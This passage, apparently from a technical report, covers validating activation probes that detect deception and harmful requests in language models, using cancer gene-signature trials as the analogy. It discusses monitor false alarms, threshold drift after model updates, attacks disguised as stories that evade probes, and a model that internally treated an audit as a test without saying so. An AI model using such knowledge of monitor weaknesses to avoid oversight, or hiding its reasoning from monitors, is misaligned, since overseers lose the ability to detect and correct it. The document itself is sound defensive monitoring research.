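On a third dataset, in which the model had to confirm that it had not used inside information, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, leaving little room for improvement. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the chosen ones on the two harder datasets, so having fewer coordinates was not enough by itself. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

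The components chosen with target labels differed between targets. The lists for the two insider-trading datasets had none in common, and only five components appeared on more than one of the three lists, compared with about four expected for random lists of the same lengths. There may be no single set of components that carries deception across datasets, or there may be many interchangeable sets, as with genes. The experiment covers only one model and one training dataset, so it can't settle which.

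In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) derived their coordinates from characters instead of a deception dataset. They had Llama 3.2 3B play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, or honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and answer ten questions about what to disclose. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of these averages. The first component cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones.

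On five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy, probes trained using only the first three components transferred better than ordinary probes for most pairs of datasets, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. Persona coordinates improved transfer between the groups, and coordinates built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters helped some probes transfer from one behaviour to the other.

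The evidence is still limited. The smallest test set has 22 transcripts, on which a detector that only guesses could easily score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Mahadik and Skapars also explored several families of characters. If they used results on the test datasets to choose among them, the gains are partly due to luck, as were the scores of the best of the 16 probes.

### One general detector or several specific ones

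Ying and colleagues found one probe that covers every kind they tested, while Natarajan and colleagues conclude that builders should match probes to particular threats. The two results are compatible because the probes had different training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained each of their candidates for a general probe on a single pair of prompts and simple facts, whereas Ying and colleagues trained theirs on labelled examples of every kind. A builder who has such examples can train a general detector on them, and the modest gain of 0.032 is little evidence of how well that detector would do.

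A detector trained on one kind of deception or harm can be more accurate on that kind, but each added detector brings more false alarms. Sixteen detectors with independent false alarms at 1% each would together flag about 15% of harmless transcripts. To keep the total near 1%, the builder has to make each threshold stricter, allowing each detector a false-alarm rate of only about 0.06%. Suppose scores follow bell curves, and a detector separates its own kind of lie from harmless text by 3 standard deviations but does not detect other kinds. It would catch about 75% of its own kind at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only about 41% at the stricter threshold.

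| Specific detectors in use | False-alarm rate allowed for each | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 58% |
| 16 | 0.0625% | 41% |

A general detector that separates every kind of deception and harm from benign examples by only 2.5 standard deviations would catch 57% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. That is about as many as a set of four specific detectors would catch together, and far more than a set of sixteen would. The specific detectors would do better than this if their false alarms overlapped, because the builder could loosen their thresholds and still keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%.

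Detecting 16 named types of lie also takes fewer than 16 detectors. Natarajan and colleagues sorted their 16 probes into four groups by how similarly they scored transcripts. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another.

Cancer researchers have grouped signatures in a similar way. *A Data Similarity-Based Strategy for Meta-analysis of Transcriptional Profiles in Cancer* sorted 633 signatures into 121 clusters and merged the 11 signatures in one cluster into a new signature. The new signature was associated with how the disease progressed in 6,011 breast-cancer patients from 21 datasets.

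It is therefore sensible to start with a general detector trained on every kind of deception and harm for which the builder has reliable examples. A specific detector is worth adding when the general one clearly misses an important kind and the extra cases caught outweigh those missed because of stricter thresholds.

### A test plan that leaves out one kind at a time

The builder can measure how much a detector depends on having seen a kind of deception before:

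1. **Define the kinds before training.** Group transcripts by how the deception arises, such as pressure from a user, an instruction to lie or an attempt to hide a mistake. Put datasets that share a scenario in the same group. If one insider-trading dataset stays in training while another is the test, the kind has not really been left out.
2. **Set aside part of every kind for testing.** Use the same test transcripts for all the comparisons below.
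3. **Train a detector on all the kinds.** This is the joint-training result.
4. **Leave out one kind and start again.** Choose the layer, features, settings and threshold without it, then test on it. Do this for every kind.
5. **Train a specific detector for each kind.** Record its results on the other kinds too, which gives the transfer matrix.
6. **Choose between specific detectors fairly.** Pick the winner on one half of a kind's transcripts and report its score on the other half, then swap the halves.
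7. **Report each kind separately.** Give the share of lies caught at the intended false-alarm rate as well as the AUROC, and state the worst result next to the average. An average of 0.90 over five kinds can include one at 0.55.

For each kind, the builder can then compare the general detector's results with and without that kind in training:

| Kind included in training | Kind left out | Likely explanation | What to do |
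|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The other kinds share a usable signal with it | Keep the general detector |
| Good | Poor | The detector needs examples of this kind | Collect more varied examples, and expect some new kinds to escape |
| Poor | Poor | One direction may not fit all the kinds, or the labels are unreliable | Check the labels, then try a specific detector |

If the builder changes the detector after seeing these results and repeats the plan, the left-out kinds of deception or harm have influenced the design. At least one kind should therefore stay out of every round until the design is final.

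The sample size for judging how the detector will do on new kinds of deception is the number of kinds tested, however many transcripts each contains. Suppose the builder leaves each of the five kinds out of training in turn, and the detector works on every one. Even if those five were a random sample of all kinds of deception, the detector could still fail on up to 45% of kinds, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). With ten successes out of ten, the limit would be 26%. The kinds researchers have collected are not a random sample, because they are the ones that someone thought of and managed to produce.

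## Fixing a detector, setting its threshold and rechecking it after changes

Doctors can rely on a gene signature even if a study of other patients would have selected different genes, as long as nobody changes the signature once testing begins. The makers of the two best-known breast-cancer tests each fixed the genes, the formula and the cut-off. Large trials then followed women whose treatment depended on the result. Builders can validate a detector in the same way, but they have to repeat some of the work whenever the language model changes.

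### Two signatures that stopped changing

Soonmyung Paik and colleagues published the formula for the Oncotype DX recurrence score in 2004. It uses 16 cancer-related genes and 5 reference genes whose expression is steady. The laboratory combines some of the genes into groups and computes

0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × oestrogen group + 1.04 × cell-division group + 0.10 × invasion group + 0.05 × CD68 − 0.08 × GSTM1 − 0.07 × BAG1,

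then rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. Every patient gets the same weights.

The TAILORx trial tested this score in 10,273 women whose cancer responded to hormones and had not reached the lymph nodes. Women with scores up to 10 received hormone treatment alone, and women with scores of 26 or more also received chemotherapy. Women with scores in between were randomly assigned to one of these two treatments. The trial's designers chose the cut-offs in advance and set them lower than the commercial ones, so that fewer women would go without chemotherapy they needed. *What Is Known about Breast Cancer in Young Women?* (2023), a review, reports that in the randomised group, 94.5% of women on hormone treatment alone were free of distant recurrence at nine years, compared with 95.0% of those who also had chemotherapy. Joseph Sparano, who led the trial, reported in 2022 that the conclusion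 still held at twelve years.

MINDACT tested the 70-gene signature in 6,693 women from nine European countries. Each woman received two risk ratings, one from the signature and one from a calculator that used clinical facts such as tumour size and grade. Women had chemotherapy if both ratings were high and went without it if both were low. When the ratings disagreed, a random draw determined which one to follow.

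The main question was how women with high clinical risk but low genomic risk fared without chemotherapy. The designers had decided in advance that the 95% confidence interval for the share alive without distant metastases at five years had to lie entirely above 92%. In the first results, from 2016, the share was 94.7%. With longer follow-up, Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues (2021) reported 95.1%, with an interval from 93.1% to 96.6%, in *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer*.

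Meeting this criterion shows that these women do well without chemotherapy, but it cannot rule out that chemotherapy would help them, because the criterion involves no comparison group. The randomised comparison of 1,497 women found a small benefit. At eight years, 92.0% of those assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant metastases, against 89.4% of the others. At that rate, about 38 women would have to undergo chemotherapy for one to avoid distant metastasis or death within eight years.

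Among women with the most common type of tumour, the difference was 5.0 percentage points for those aged 50 or younger and 0.2 points for older women. *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* calls the benefit for younger women significant, but the confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 10.4 points. US guidelines do not recommend the test for younger women. The follow-up narrowed the group for whom doctors should use the signature but did not change its 70 genes.

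Although the formula was fixed, a change in the solution used to extract RNA shifted the MINDACT results for about eight months in 2009 and 2010, and the laboratory rated some 160 low-risk women as high-risk. A language-model detector's verdicts can similarly shift when something earlier in the process changes, even if the builder leaves the detector untouched.

### The Duke University trials

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published signatures that were supposed to predict which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. They derived the signatures from laboratory-grown cancer cells that were sensitive or resistant to each drug. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the results. The published methods were too incomplete to follow, so they worked backwards from the data to find out what the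 Duke team had done.

*Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009) describes several errors. Some gene lists had slipped by one row, so each entry was the gene next to the one the software had selected. For some drugs, the original team had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", which could steer patients towards the drug least likely to help them. Some test samples appeared more than once, with contradictory labels, and one list included genes that the chip didn't measure.

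By then, Duke was running three trials that used the signatures to choose patients' drugs. It suspended them in 2009, commissioned an outside review and restarted them in early 2010. The reviewers had not seen the latest critique by Baggerly and Coombes. Duke stopped the trials for good only after a newsletter, The Cancer Letter, reported in July 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Journals retracted the main papers, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had falsified data.

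The US Institute of Medicine responded with rules in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). Under these rules, researchers should release their data and code and confirm the test on samples not used to develop it. They should also lock down the whole procedure, including the computation, before a trial begins. If the test will guide treatment, they should consult the Food and Drug Administration first.

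Slips like Duke's are easy to make with detectors. One script may count layers from 0 and another from 1, or a feature list may lose its first row. To make such errors visible, the builder can store the following with each detector:

- the exact version of the model, its chat template and the code that extracts activations;
- the layer, the token positions and the rule for combining token scores;
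- the probe weights, or the feature list with the SAE file that defines those features;
- the threshold and the harmless transcripts used to set it;
- the labelled data and the code that recreate the detector from scratch;
- twenty or so transcripts with their correct scores, which anyone who installs the detector can rerun.

### Why AUROC hides the working point

A fixed detector runs at one threshold, but the AUROC averages over all of them. If t(f) is the true-positive rate at false-alarm rate f, then

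AUROC = ∫₀¹ t(f) df.

AUROC averages the share of real cases a detector catches over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. A team that can tolerate at most 1% false alarms uses only the first hundredth of that range, which contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Two detectors can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.99 even though one catches nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and the other catches 99% of real cases there.

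Llorente-Saguer reported both measures for three ways of finding a harm direction, averaged over 12 small models, and for four published safety classifiers. The table also gives the true-positive rate we would expect from the AUROC if the scores of both classes followed normal distributions of equal width, calculated as Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33).

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms, bell-curve prediction | Caught at 1% false alarms, measured |
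|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 96% | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 89% | 93% |
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 74% | 80% |
| Mean-difference direction | 0.975 | 67% | 71% |
| Angle from a direction | 0.962 | 57% | 61% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 55% | 58% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 44% | 30% |

The three direction methods all have AUROCs above 0.96, but they catch between 61% and 80% of harmful requests. The bell-curve column predicts most of that spread, because a 0.02 difference in AUROC is large when the values are close to 1. For ShieldGemma, however, the prediction is 14 points too high, and nobody could have told from its AUROC alone that it would miss about 70% of harmful requests.

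The true-positive rate at 1% false alarms also depends on which harmless cases are used to set the threshold. ShieldGemma did worst against XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Anyone who quotes this rate should therefore say what the harmless cases were.

A detector's performance also depends on how it reads the model. On four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to the last token of each prompt, with and without the model's chat template. Adding the template raised the AUROC from 0.972 to 0.993 and the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 69% to 91%.

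### Counting the alarms

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a real case. A million transcripts then contain 100 real cases and 999,900 harmless ones. A detector that catches 80% of real cases at 1% false alarms raises 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so reviewers would read about 126 transcripts for each case they find. In general, if a share π of transcripts are real cases,

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

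For half of the alarms to be real, f has to be about πt, which here is 0.008%. Few detectors still catch much at such a strict threshold. The next table shows the results for a detector with bell-curve scores and an AUROC of 0.982.

| False-alarm rate | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million transcripts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
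| 0.1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 100 | 19% |

A second check can do better than a stricter threshold. Suppose a slower classifier reads everything flagged at the 1% setting, keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. That leaves 67 real cases and 500 false alarms. With a threshold strict enough to raise only 500 false alarms, the first detector alone would catch 37 real cases. The builder has to measure the 95% on transcripts the first detector flagged, since these are harder to dismiss than ordinary ones.

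### Choosing the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold is to score harmless transcripts from the setting where the detector will run. To allow 1% false alarms, the builder scores 10,000 of them and puts the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. For a 0.01% rate, the threshold depends on the single highest score, so rereading the top few transcripts for wrong labels matters even more. Confirming a rate this low also takes tens of thousands more harmless transcripts, based on the counts given earlier.

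Schwarz instead set thresholds from harmful requests, at a level that 95 out of 100 of them exceeded. On same-topic pairs, his main probes then blocked most of the legitimate requests. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same activations and with thresholds set the same way, mostly made the opposite error, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Choosing new thresholds on some of the pairs and testing on others still left the main probes with an error rate of 23% to 33%, averaged over the two classes. A new threshold can correct for a shift in all the scores, but it can't separate classes whose scores overlap.

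A builder can also choose the threshold by weighing the two kinds of error. Kramár and colleagues picked the one that minimised

50 × (false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts) + 5 × (share of attacks missed)

on their validation data. These weights imply a judgement about costs. If a miss costs M, a false alarm costs A and a share π of requests are attacks, the expected cost per request is

(1 − π) × A × (false-alarm rate) + π × M × (share missed).

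Matching the two formulas gives M/A = (1 − π)/(10π). If one request in 10,000 is an attack, using these weights means counting a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would give a ratio of about 100. A team that has an opinion about this ratio can calculate the weights from it.

### When the model changes

Llorente-Saguer carried over four harm directions, each from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. One was the Gemma 3 direction described earlier, which worked badly after tuning.

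| Model family | Angle between the base and tuned directions | AUROC on the tuned model: its own direction, then the base direction | Caught at 1% false alarms: own direction, then base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987, 0.988 | 82%, 82% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975, 0.973 | 64%, 60% |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.988, 0.978 | 83%, 75% |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.979, 0.922 | 75%, 18% |

In the other three families, the old direction worked nearly as well as a new one. A new direction fitted to the tuned Gemma model worked well, so the model still represented harm in a form that a linear detector could use, but the direction had moved. Llorente-Saguer doesn't establish why Gemma differs, so a builder can't tell in advance which updates will require a new direction.

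These figures assume a new threshold for each model. A deployed detector also keeps its old threshold, which can fail even when the direction still separates the cases well. Suppose an update lowers every score by half a standard deviation. The AUROC doesn't change, because the order of the scores is the same. But the bell-curve detector from the alarm table, set for 1% false alarms, catches 55% of real cases instead of 74%. If the scores rise by the same amount instead, its false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 3.4%.

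The retest therefore has to check the threshold and the direction separately, on transcripts reserved for the purpose. The number of real cases it needs depends on the smallest drop worth noticing. To detect a fall in the true-positive rate from t₀ to t₁ with 80% probability, while raising the alarm wrongly only 5% of the time, the builder needs about

(1.64 × √(t₀(1 − t₀)) + 0.84 × √(t₁(1 − t₁)))² / (t₀ − t₁)²

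real cases, if t₀ is already well known. For the Llama drop this is about 180, and for the smaller Qwen2.5 drop about 680. The formula isn't reliable for very small samples, but 20 cases are plenty to notice a collapse like Gemma's, since the old rate would catch about 15 of them and the new one three or four.

This leads to a rule for every change to the model's weights, its chat template or the code that reads its activations:

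1. Before the new version goes live, run the old detector with its old threshold on 3,000 harmless transcripts. At a true rate of 1%, the count should be between about 20 and 40. If it isn't, set a new threshold on other harmless transcripts.
2. With the threshold correct, run the detector on 20 real cases. If it catches far fewer than before, stop and retrain it on the new model.
3. If it passes, repeat the test with about 200 real cases. Decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable.
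4. Treat a retrained detector as a new one, and test it on left-out kinds of deception and harm again.
5. Until the detector has passed, rely on a monitor that reads only the text.

A change in numerical precision alone requires less rechecking, since Khatri found that it altered very few verdicts on identical text. The builder should also repeat the first step periodically on fresh traffic, because users change even if the model stays the same.

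Stored cases of harmful requests stay valid when the model changes because users wrote the text. Stored cases of deception are harder to reuse because they contain the old model's words. The new model's activations while reading those words may differ from its activations while deceiving someone itself, so the builder needs some fresh cases from the new model. Training can also change a model's activations, sometimes in ways that hide what the detector is built to detect. Gene-expression tests don't have this problem because tumours don't adapt to them.

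### Detectors in use

A threshold that works in one setting can fail in another, as happened with Google's probes for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes and set their thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

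| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 48% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 42% |
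| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 21% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a very long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request until the probe misses it. Taking the highest moving average catches the request but raises many false alarms on long harmless prompts, for the same reason as on long replies. The windowed probe computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens, using learned weights that are higher for informative tokens, and takes the highest result. It nearly matched a probe trained directly on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train.

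The researchers also combined the windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and those in between go to Gemini. Sending Gemini about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. None of this made much difference against attackers who adapt to the defence.

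Anthropic is also moving towards monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

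*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. A monitor based on these descriptions still needs a rule for which ones raise an alarm, and that rule has a false-alarm rate.

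Anthropic has published a detection rate at 1% false alarms for a different monitor, one that doesn't use a probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures are measured against that classifier's labels, so harmful conversations that both systems missed don't lower them.
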